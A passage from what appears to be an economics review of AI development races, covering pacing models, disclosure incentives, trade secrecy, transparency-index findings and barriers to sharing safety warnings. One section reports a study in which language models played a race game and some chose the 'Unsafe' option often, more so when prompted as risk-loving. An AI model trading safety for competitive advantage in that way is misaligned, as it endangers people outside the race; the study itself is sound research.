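| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | Pacing, but not racing |

The firms in the middle row are in something like a stag hunt. The first row is more worrying, because those firms would still race at a constant hazard of 4% a year, which amounts to a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. They care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the losses to society would find it easier to pace.

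Pacing can also come too late. If the firms are already above the threshold when they consider slowing down, profits stay flat during a pause while the danger continues. With a hazard of 10% and the other numbers as before, both firms do better by racing on if safety would take more than about 3.2 years to catch up.

When safety progresses faster, firms give up less by holding back. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. But a discovery that only makes it less dangerous to overshoot the threshold lowers the hazard and pushes the firms towards racing. The effect of sharing safety information in this model therefore depends on whether it makes the threshold advance faster or makes overshooting it less dangerous.

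### When rivals can hide their progress

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms see each other's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as the fixed time *L* that a new system spends inside the company before release. A firm that cheats by racing in secret gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterward.

Pacing can survive a longer lag when the hazard is higher. In the example above, a hazard of 6% a year allows a lag of about one year, and a hazard of 10% allows about five years and nine months. Below 5%, an agreement to pace would fail even with a very short lag, and above 15% pacing can survive any lag. Firms facing a hazard between 5% and 15% would therefore gain from a credible way to show each other their unreleased work. The paper suggests stationing outside evaluators inside the companies, which was also part of the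 2026 proposals to pace AI. In this version of the model, unreleased systems cause no harm. If they could, secret racing would be dangerous sooner, and firms would have slightly more reason not to cheat.

This seems to conflict with the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu and their colleagues, in which revealing capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but disclosure has a different use there. Teams in those models learn from it where they stand. In the pacing model, both firms know where they started, and each uses disclosure to check whether the other is still keeping to the agreed speed. The static models leave out this second use because their teams have no later move with which to respond.

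In a real race, if Marlow announces that it has drawn level, Kestrel learns both that the race is close and that Marlow has been moving faster than it promised. Which matters more depends on whether Kestrel can still retaliate. The pacing model has no finishing line, so retaliation always hurts the cheat. If a small lead would settle the race for good, the threat of retaliation is empty, and the warning from the static models matters more.

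Even when retaliation works, a little more transparency can do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can stop developing a technology but cannot start again. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, because whoever stops first knows that the other will follow. If the news takes too long, both may race until there is a disaster. In one numerical example, racing forever can be an equilibrium once the average delay exceeds 15 units of time.

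In an extension of the model, each firm suspects that its rival is of a type that will never stop. Two firms with moderate trust can agree to stop on the same day. As detection gets faster, each is tempted to continue past that day to check that the other has really stopped, since checking no longer takes long. In one example, each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%. Cutting the average detection delay below about 2.3 units destroys the agreement, and both firms race to disaster. Cooperation returns only when the delay falls below about 0.56, because it is then worthwhile for a firm to stop first and wait for its rival to follow. So little trust can be enough because the hazard in this example is extreme, with a disaster arriving after one unit of time on average. Still, two governments that plan to inspect each other should probably not assume that a half-built inspection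 system is better than none.

### Short races and long ones

Retaliation also needs time to work. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines how the length of a race changes behaviour. It uses evolutionary game theory, simulating a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is earning more and occasionally try something at random, rather than working out each player's best plan.

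A safe developer needs *W* rounds to finish. Working safely costs *c* a round, and working unsafely is *s* times as fast. The developers share a benefit *b* in each round, and the first to finish wins a prize *B*. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings.

In a short race the prize dwarfs everything else. Two safe developers split it and receive *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner but may lose the lot, so they average (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W*. Both are therefore better off safe when

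*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But safe behaviour spreads through the population only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If a developer meets both kinds equally often, working unsafely earns three times as much prize money as working safely, before accounting for speed and setbacks.

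If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety anyway, so regulation changes nothing. Between the thresholds, they work unsafely although they would all be better off working safely, so regulation helps. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk for everybody, and enforcing safety leaves developers worse off. Han and colleagues also added developers that begin safely and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race, this doesn't change the thresholds, because a developer that waits to see its rival work unsafely is already behind and never catches up.

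In a long race the prize is too distant to matter, and developers care about each round's income. The risk of exposure then becomes important, because a developer caught doing unsafe work loses that round's income. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gives the payoffs. If *b* is 4, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1.5, with a 50% chance of exposure and a 20% chance of a setback, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 1.2 each. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one earns 1.8 and the unsafe one 0.96, because customers switch to the safe developer after an exposure. Safety therefore spreads, although everyone would earn more if all of them took the risk. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

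That advice does not apply to catastrophic risk, because welfare in this model means the developers' average earnings. Han and colleagues report that their results also hold when the developers share the damage from a setback, but welfare still excludes people outside the race. A regulator that included them would want safety at much lower values of *p*.

Cimpeanu and colleagues varied who competes with whom in simulated races. When a few developers have many more rivals than the rest, unsafe behaviour becomes rarer in almost every condition, whereas arranging the developers on a regular grid has little effect. The team suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected firms. The simulated populations had at least 100 members, so the results provide little evidence about a contest among a handful of frontier AI developers.

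### Deploying now or waiting to learn

States that race for a technology also have to decide when to use it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states whose technical knowledge grows by chance, so the laggard may catch up or overtake. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

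In the dynamic model, evenly matched rivals are the most dangerous pair only if hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, whereas in the static models they are the most dangerous whenever capabilities are public. A very hostile state that is slightly behind can win only by deploying something it does not understand, and the leader may then cut corners too, to get in first. Once the hostile state draws level, it has a fair chance of winning without that gamble, so the risk falls. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe compare the state that is slightly behind to a runner who is behind but still in contention, and who is more tempted to take a short cut than either the leaders or the stragglers. Giving technical knowledge to such a rival could therefore make the race safer.

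The model also includes risk compensation, in which people take more risks because each risk has become smaller. Suppose both states use a weak version of a technology that has a 2% risk of disaster, and avoid a powerful version because its risk is 20%. Researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 10%. If this persuades the states to switch, the overall risk rises from 2% to 10%. If the researchers had cut it to 1%, switching would have made everyone safer. Small safety improvements are more likely to increase the overall risk between rivals whose enmity is low, because bitter enemies would have deployed the dangerous version anyway.

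These results suggest that rivals should be careful about what they share and what they ask for in return. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because each side loses something valuable if it cheats.

### People and language models in a race game

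Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a version of the evolutionary model on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and always paid 1.4 units more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, or half that for a tie. The winner then faced a possible setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

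The two researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a 60% maximum as with a 90% one, and their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The first result is less surprising given how little risk a player needs to take. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize, and it carries only a 10% chance of a setback even in the 90% group.

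The finding in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The strongest pattern was imitation. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, those whose opponent had just played Unsafe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next. The effect of position was weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed.

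The rules may also explain why laggards took more risks. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe every time, collect the extra money and risk nothing. A company whose failed experiment could kill its own staff takes a real risk even when it is behind. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people match a rival's recklessness, but much weaker evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. It provides no direct evidence about catastrophes that hit everyone, because each player's risks fell only on that player. It also couldn't test the effects of disclosure, since every player saw the rival's moves and progress throughout.

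Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model's behaviour also varied less than people's did. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns and found human players in all of them, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

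The models' responses to falling behind depended on how the prompt described the company's executive. In races with three to five players and no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of decisions when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe in 63% of decisions when it was leading and 50% when it was last.

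It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They describe their findings as exploratory. The study is a good reason not to use language models as stand-ins for human competitors. It provides very little evidence of how an AI system would behave in a real race, where a prompt would not label one of the options "Unsafe".

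### Rushed science and drug companies that may not race

Structural biology offers evidence from researchers whose careers are at stake. They work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and whoever publishes a structure first gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records objective measures of each structure's quality. They found that the structures with the greatest scientific promise attracted more competitors, took less time to complete and were of lower quality.

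Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also looked at scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The pattern was weaker among them, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the drop in quality. This supports the assumption in the race models that safety trades off against performance, because the scientists saved time by doing less careful work. But a poor structure does limited harm, and another team can redo it. Researchers who expected to die from their own mistakes would presumably be more careful, though the study does not show by how much.

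*Racing to Invest?* (1994), by Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson, found little sign of a race in the drug industry, where one seems even more likely because patents reward whoever comes first. The paper used data on individual research programmes inside ten large drug companies. Each company's spending was only weakly connected to its rivals' spending, after allowing for scientific opportunities open to every company. If the companies had been racing, they should have reacted strongly to one another's spending. A company's research also tended to go better when its rivals' research was going well, which suggests that the companies were learning from one another.

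One likely reason is that several companies can make money from different drugs for the same disease, so second place is still worth having. The study measured investment, not safety, and it can't show whether AI developers are racing. But it does show that strong rivals with valuable patents at stake don't automatically behave as the models predict. Before assuming that a group of AI companies will cut corners to win, it would be worth checking whether each one changes its spending and testing schedule when a competitor pulls ahead.

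## Why firms keep technical knowledge secret

Drug companies can let rivals learn from their research partly because patents protect the drugs they sell. In most other industries patents protect much less, and firms rely more on secrecy. A firm may keep its methods secret even when a rival would pay well for them.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

Suppose Kestrel has found an additive that halves the charging time of its cells. The recipe would save Marlow a year of work, which might be worth more to Marlow than Kestrel would lose by strengthening a rival. The sale may still fall through. Marlow won't pay much for an additive it knows nothing about, since it may already have something similar. But if Kestrel describes the additive well enough for Marlow to judge it, Marlow has the recipe and no longer needs to pay.

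In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) called this a "fundamental paradox", which economists now call the disclosure paradox. It also applies to safety warnings. Marlow's engineers, for example, doubted an instruction to test every cell below freezing when it came without an explanation. A confidentiality agreement can help, but Marlow may refuse to sign one if its own chemists are working on a similar additive and it fears being sued later.

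The paradox is part of a wider appropriability problem, which is that inventors have difficulty capturing the value of their inventions. Copying information costs almost nothing, so the first buyer can resell it and destroy the seller's monopoly. A firm that uses its knowledge to make something reveals part of it, and employees take more with them when they change jobs. Legal rights prevent only some of these losses. In Arrow's example, tests show that a metal resists high heat, and another inventor then decides to examine related metals. That inventor is using the discovery, but it is hard to imagine a patent law that would make him pay for it.

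When rivals benefit from a firm's research without paying for it, economists call the benefit a spillover. Spillovers are good for society once the knowledge exists, because it costs almost nothing to let everyone use it. But they reduce the reward for producing knowledge, so Arrow expected private firms to do too little research. Patents and secrecy raise the reward by restricting who can use the results.

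### Patents, secrecy and lead time

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention, normally for twenty years, in exchange for publishing how it works. Secrecy is cheap and has no expiry date, but it does not protect a firm against a rival that makes the same discovery. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) points out that a patent does. This ought to favour patents in a technology race, if Huntington was right that separate laboratories tend to reach the same answer at about the same time. A firm can also rely on lead time, selling as much as it can before others catch up.

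Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, reported what American manufacturers actually did. They surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in 1994 and asked managers for what share of their recent innovations each method had protected the firm's competitive advantage. The averages were:

| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 52.8% | 38.4% |
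| Secrecy | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Manufacturing capabilities | 45.6% | 43.0% |
| Sales and service | 42.7% | 30.7% |
| Patents | 34.8% | 23.3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because firms often use several methods for one innovation. A chemical company might patent one part of an invention and keep another part secret.

Secrecy is clearly the top method for protecting manufacturing processes. Customers and rivals can examine a product, but a process stays inside the factory. This also weakens process patents, because their owners have trouble detecting infringement. Patents did better in medical equipment (effective for 54.7% of new products) and drugs (50.2%), but they were not the top method in any industry when Cohen and colleagues counted firms of all sizes.

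Secrecy had also become much more important since a similar survey in 1983. Of the 33 industries covered by both surveys, none ranked secrecy first or second for protecting products in 1983, but 24 did in 1994. The surveys' questions differed, so the size of the change is uncertain. Managers had also become more worried about disclosure. When asked about the latest invention they had chosen not to patent, 24% said their main reason was the information a patent would reveal.

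These figures count every innovation equally, whatever its value, so a method that protects only a tenth of a firm's innovations might still protect most of its profits. They also cover manufacturing in the 1990s and provide little direct evidence about software or AI.

### When research leaks to a rival

If spillovers discourage research, rivals might do better by planning it together. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin, 1988) shows when joint planning leads to more research.

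Two firms sell the same product. Each first chooses *x*, the amount by which its own research will reduce its cost of making one unit. Each firm also gets a fraction β of its rival's cost reduction for free. This fraction, the spillover rate, ranges from 0, when nothing leaks, to 1, when everything does. The firms then choose how much to produce.

For a numerical version, let the price be 200 minus total output, let each unit cost 100 to make before any research, and let a cut of *x* cost 2*x*². If the rival's research cuts its own cost by *y*, a firm's best output is

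*q* = (100 + (2 − β)*x* + (2β − 1)*y*)/3,

and its profit is *q*² − 2*x*².

The sign of (2β − 1) determines whether Kestrel's research helps or hurts Marlow. The research makes Kestrel a stronger competitor, which reduces Marlow's sales, but the part that leaks lowers Marlow's costs. These effects cancel when β is one half, and Marlow loses below that value and gains above it.

A firm that plans alone ignores this effect on its rival. An extra unit of cost-cutting raises its own profit from sales by 2*q*(2 − β)/3. If the firms choose research to maximise their combined profit, they add the effect on the other firm, 2*q*(2β − 1)/3, for a total gain of 2*q*(1 + β)/3. In either case they expand research until the gain equals 4*x*, the cost of another unit. Joint planning therefore produces more research only if 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, which means β must be above one half.

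| Spillover rate β | Each firm's *x*, planned separately | Each firm's *x*, planned jointly | Price, separate | Price, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 5.9 | 125 | 129 |
| 0.25 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 124 | 127 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 124 | 124 |
| 0.75 | 7.9 | 11.7 | 124 | 120 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 125 | 114 |

Buyers should welcome joint research when secrets are hard to keep, but when they are easy to keep, the firms may use joint planning to agree to limit their research effort.

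Planning research together is different from handing over the results. In the first row, each firm has cut its cost by 12.5 and kept its methods secret. Assume that their discoveries are different, so a firm that had both would cut its cost by 25. Using the formula for output and subtracting what each has already spent on research gives these profits, with Kestrel's first:

| | Marlow discloses | Marlow keeps its secret |
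|---|---|---|
| **Kestrel discloses** | 1,424, 1,424 | 799, 1,788 |
| **Kestrel keeps its secret** | 1,788, 799 | 1,094, 1,094 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both firms keep their secrets and earn 1,094 each instead of 1,424.

### Sharing data on demand and costs

Firms also hold information about the market and about themselves. In the 1980s, economists asked whether rivals would gain by agreeing in advance to share it, and got answers that seemed to contradict one another. Xavier Vives (1984), in *Duopoly Information Equilibrium*, and Esther Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied news about demand. Gal-Or turned to costs in *Information Transmission* (1986). For firms selling similar products, the main results are:

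| Information | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| The state of demand in a shared market | Keep it secret | Share it |
| A firm's own costs | Share it | Keep it secret |

Firms choose quantities when they have to commit to a capacity, as with a battery factory, and the price then adjusts. If Kestrel tells its rival Marlow that demand will be strong, Marlow builds more capacity and takes sales from Kestrel just when they are most valuable. If the firms set prices instead, the same news leads Marlow to charge more, which helps Kestrel.

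The pattern reverses for costs. Suppose the price is 120 minus total output, Marlow's cost is 30 a unit, and Kestrel's is either 15 or 45, with equal chances. If Kestrel keeps its cost secret, Marlow plans for the average and makes 30 units, and Kestrel earns 956 on average. If Kestrel always reveals its cost, Marlow makes 25 units when Kestrel's cost is low and 35 when it is high. Kestrel then earns 1,000 on average, because Marlow produces less when Kestrel produces more. If the firms competed on price instead, Marlow would respond to a low-cost rival by cutting its own price, so Kestrel would rather not reveal its cost.

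Michael Raith (1996) showed in *A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that almost all earlier models were special cases of a single one. Whether firms want to share information depends largely on whether they are uncertain about the same thing, such as demand in a shared market, or about something specific to each of them. Even firms that choose quantities may want to share news about demand if each sells to its own group of customers.

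A firm's costs are a form of capability information, since they show how good it is at making the product. In these models, as in the race models, disclosure helps when it leads a weaker rival to retreat and hurts when it provokes a rival to compete harder. But the firms must commit to sharing before they know what they will learn. A firm that could choose afterwards would share good news and hide bad news, so its rivals would come to suspect that a silent firm was hiding bad news.

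### Rivals who trade know-how

Rivals do sometimes give each other technical help. Eric von Hippel (1987), in *Cooperation between Rivals*, found that engineers at competing American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap, routinely helped one another. They answered technical questions, trained rivals' workers for free and sometimes visited a competitor's plant to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Nobody kept a formal record of this help, but an engineer who asked for it was expected to give help later.

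Engineers at rival firms can escape the prisoner's dilemma because they expect to need each other again. If Kestrel and Marlow play the disclosure game above every year with fresh discoveries, a firm gains 364 this year by taking the other's secret and withholding its own, but it loses 330 in every later year if the other then stops sharing. Sharing can last if the chance of another round is at least about 53%. It is harder to sustain near the end of a race, when one firm may soon win and stop needing help.

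Firms also have more reason to keep more valuable know-how secret. Von Hippel argued that firms benefit from trading know-how when each piece is useful but gives little competitive advantage. A steel mill, for example, would be much more willing to let a rival learn how to fix a furnace than to let it learn a method that halved the cost of steel.

Jeremy Stein (2008) gave another reason for rivals to talk in *Conversations among Competitors*. In his model, rivals take turns improving an idea, and each can find the next improvement only if the other has revealed the last one. In a simplified example, keeping an idea exclusive is worth 4 to a firm, Kestrel. If Kestrel tells its rival, Marlow, there is a 60% chance that Marlow will think of an improvement worth 10 to Kestrel and report it back. Talking gives up the 4 but brings in 6 on average, so Kestrel talks. Marlow reports back because it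 hopes for a further improvement in return. If both knew that Marlow's reply would end the conversation, Marlow would keep quiet and Kestrel would have no reason to start.

Stein also found that undeveloped ideas can travel far through a network of competitors, while more valuable ones stay within small groups. So even when rivals' researchers talk at conferences, they may not be sharing their most valuable ideas.

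Fourteen American chipmakers and the US government set up a more formal arrangement, the research consortium SEMATECH, in 1987, when Japanese firms were taking much of the market. The members were unwilling to share their most sensitive manufacturing methods, and SEMATECH moved towards working with their equipment suppliers.

Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, compared SEMATECH's members with other American chipmakers and estimated that the consortium led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. If SEMATECH had mainly committed firms to do research that benefits everyone, spending should have risen. The fall suggests that members were sharing results and avoiding duplicate work. Similarly, in the separate-planning column of the table on spillovers, each firm does half as much research when β goes from 0 to 1, but its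 total cost reduction stays at 12.5. The SEMATECH estimate isn't conclusive, since firms chose whether to join and may have differed in other ways.

### What AI developers no longer publish

AI developers used to publish a good deal of their technical knowledge. In 2020, OpenAI disclosed the size of its GPT-3 model and the mix of its training data. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the raw reasoning of its o1 model. A rival could have used that reasoning to train its own model.

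*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The drop exaggerates the change in disclosure, because the index became stricter and only nine of its 100 criteria stayed the same. The index also scored a different group of companies, and only seven submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before.

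There is better evidence that companies have cut back on particular disclosures. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the index, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not do so in 2025. Only about half the companies described the stages of training and the purpose of each, a smaller share than in earlier years.

The pattern of secrecy resembles the one among manufacturers in 1994, in that customers can try the product but companies keep the process private. On average, companies met 69% of the index's criteria on how they release their models, but only 26% of those on computing power and 15% of those on the properties of their training data. Amazon, Google and OpenAI met none of the criteria for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and design. Even among the five companies in the index that let anyone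 download their models, only IBM released the code needed to train the model. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's 2026 AI Index, likewise reports that developers rarely share training code.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies withhold information about training data because of copyright lawsuits, that they may see their computing power as a competitive advantage, and that publishing the results of risk tests could expose them to legal claims. Only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Companies may have other reasons for secrecy, and Anthropic and Google have defended some of theirs on security grounds.

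The security argument has some force. Detailed training methods could be an information hazard, because they might help a criminal group or a hostile government build a dangerous model without safeguards. Publishing them would also help a company's close rivals catch up, and in the race models this can lower safety. A company may therefore be right to keep a method secret even if its real motive is profit.

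But the risk of misuse is a poor explanation for some of what companies withhold. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure its model. That information would show whether a high score reflected real ability or memorised answers, and it would be of little use to an attacker. Figures for the energy used in training would also be of little use to an attacker. Eight companies described how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues argue that companies can do this with little or no loss of security.

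IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and Wan and colleagues conclude that openness is largely a matter of choice. But openness is probably harder for some companies than others. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, a tiny fraction of what frontier models cost, and it sells mainly to businesses that want to know what they are buying. Developers revealed the least about computing power for the models believed to have used the most. If only one leading developer published its methods, it would be in the position of the firm that earned 799 in the disclosure game.

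A rule that applies to every firm removes that penalty. The European Union's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models sold there to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues expect this to make companies more open about data. But a summary reveals far less than a recipe, so it should do little to help a rival build a competing model.

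## Why warnings and safety findings go unshared

Firms often keep safety information from rivals as well as technical know-how, even though a firm can share warnings without revealing its methods. Kestrel's report of fires in cold batteries, for example, would do little to help Marlow build a better battery, and it could prevent an accident that would hurt both firms. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a survey of how AI developers handle reports of flaws, found little evidence that they pass these reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

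### What a warning costs the firm that gives it

Kestrel's warning hurts only Kestrel and mostly benefits Marlow. Customers may decide that Kestrel's cells are unsafe, although a silent competitor's cells may be worse. Kestrel might even prefer Marlow to have a fire if Marlow's customers would then switch to Kestrel.

A written account of an accident can also end up in court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a work on insurance for AI systems, argues that firms and insurers who want to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury their findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance and no reason to expect AI to be different. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which deals with India, lists fear of regulatory reprisals as a barrier to reporting, along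 with damage to reputation and uncertainty about liability.

Safety information can also reveal capabilities, as Kestrel's fire report would. An AI developer that reported a flaw in an unreleased model would reveal that the model existed, and perhaps some of what it could do.

Kestrel could send its report to a neutral body instead, but it would have to trust that body to keep the report secret. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a case from January 2003 in which NGSS, a software security firm, cut its ties with CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government. NGSS claimed that CERT had passed NGSS's information about vulnerabilities to third parties, including potential competitors.

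Firms also can't pass on reports they never collect. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compared AI companies' policies on reporting flaws with 319 incidents that affected those companies between 2011 and 2024. Toxic content and false or misleading information made up 47% of the incidents, but only a minority of the companies explicitly accepted reports of harmful output.

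Legal protection could remove some of these obstacles. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which protect firms that report, and tiered disclosure, in which trusted technical bodies see the details and everyone else sees the general lessons. Blanket immunity would go too far, because it would also remove a reason for firms to be careful. A narrower rule could keep the report from being used in court but leave the firm liable for the accident. Aviation uses similar limited protections.

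### The sum, the weakest link and the best shot

Published safety findings are what economists call a public good, because one person's use of them leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone from using them. People tend to provide too little of a public good because each can free-ride, benefiting from what others provide without contributing.

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) showed that the severity of this problem depends on how people's efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates three possibilities with a city's defences. Safety may depend on the builders' total effort, on the lowest point of the wall (the weakest link, where attackers will climb over), or on only the highest of several walls (the best shot).

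Suppose that *F* units of effort make batteries safe with probability *F*/(1 + *F*), and that each unit costs 1. Safe batteries are worth 16 to Kestrel and 9 to Marlow. Working alone, Kestrel would stop at 3 units and Marlow at 2, because further effort would cost them more than it was worth. Varian's method then gives these results:

| What safety depends on | Effort each laboratory chooses | Chance of safety | Best chance for the two together |
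|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | Kestrel 3, Marlow 0 | 75% | 80% |
| Weakest link | Up to 2 each | Up to 67% | 72% |
| Best shot | Kestrel 3 and Marlow 0, or Kestrel 0 and Marlow 2 | 75% or 67% | 80% |

Under the best-shot rule, Varian expects the firm with the most to gain for its money to do all the work. But in this example Kestrel nets 9 by doing the work itself and 10.7 by relying on Marlow's two units, so it has good reason to wait for Marlow to start. Hirshleifer likewise found that the shortfall is worst under the best-shot rule and mildest under the weakest-link rule, where a firm that slacks off lowers its own safety. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed the theory.

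Accident records usually follow the sum rule, since a pattern may show up only when firms combine their files. Firms that pool records therefore need to specify what each must contribute. A good fire test is closer to a best shot, because one laboratory can develop it for everybody. The test is easier to publish than to develop, and the firms may need to pay somebody to develop it.

The weakest-link rule applies when a single company's accident would ruin the whole industry or harm everyone. Kestrel then gains nothing by being more careful than Marlow, but it can gain by lowering Marlow's cost of care. If Kestrel's methods cut that cost from 1 to 0.56 per unit, Marlow will increase its care to 3 units if Kestrel does the same. The chance of safety rises from 67% to 75%, and Kestrel's net benefit rises from 8.7 to 9 even if Marlow pays nothing for the help. A careful firm therefore has a selfish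 reason to share its safety methods with the least careful one.

Varian also found that adding firms with different costs makes the system safer under the sum rule. It makes the system less safe under the weakest-link rule, because a larger group is more likely to include a firm that finds care very expensive.

The weakest-link rule also complicates liability. If the law fully compensates a firm for any accident, that firm has no reason to take precautions. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if its care fell below a set standard. But a negligence rule makes a firm's internal safety records more useful to the people suing it, which gives the firm more reason to hide them.

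### When sharing replaces spending

Even rivals that agree to share may then do less safety work of their own. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that protect their computer systems against breaches. Each firm decides how much to spend, and with sharing it also benefits from part of the other's spending for free.

In the simplest version, a pound of spending that the rival shares protects a firm as well as a pound of its own. Suppose each firm would spend 10 if neither shared, but each shares half of its work. Each then spends 6.7 and benefits from another 3.3 of its rival's spending, so both are as secure as before at two thirds of the cost.

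This arrangement is fragile. If Kestrel stops sharing while Marlow continues, Marlow has to spend 10 again. Half of that still benefits Kestrel, so Kestrel now needs to spend only 5. If Marlow stops sharing too, Kestrel spends 10 whether or not it shares, so it gains nothing by sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms left to choose for themselves will share nothing. The model reaches this result even though it leaves out embarrassment and lawsuits and assumes that neither firm profits from the other's breaches.

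Sharing can raise or lower firms' security, depending on how their efforts combine. Suppose a breach costs a firm 100, and its chance of a breach is 1/((*x* + 1)(*y* + 1)), where *x* is its own spending and *y* is the part of its rival's spending that it benefits from. Without sharing, each firm spends 9 and has a 10% chance of a breach. If each shares three quarters of its work, each spends 4, but the chance falls to 5%.

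The paper also gives an example with a different formula in which sharing makes breaches more likely. A firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the increase in its expected losses, but this leaves out losses to anyone else. If a breach did twenty times as much damage to outsiders as to the firm, sharing would leave society worse off. With a technology that could cause a catastrophe, the ratio could be far higher.

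To stop firms free-riding, Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for its rival's actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy in return. Each firm would then want to prevent the other's breaches as much as its own. But the organisation setting the charges would need to verify every loss and know how likely breaches ought to be, which would be difficult if firms hid their accidents.

### When sharing encourages spending

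Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result by including customers. In their model, two firms choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, then set prices. When Kestrel shares its security findings with Marlow, customers trust Marlow's products more. But Kestrel bears what the paper calls leakage costs, because news of its breaches may get out and put customers off.

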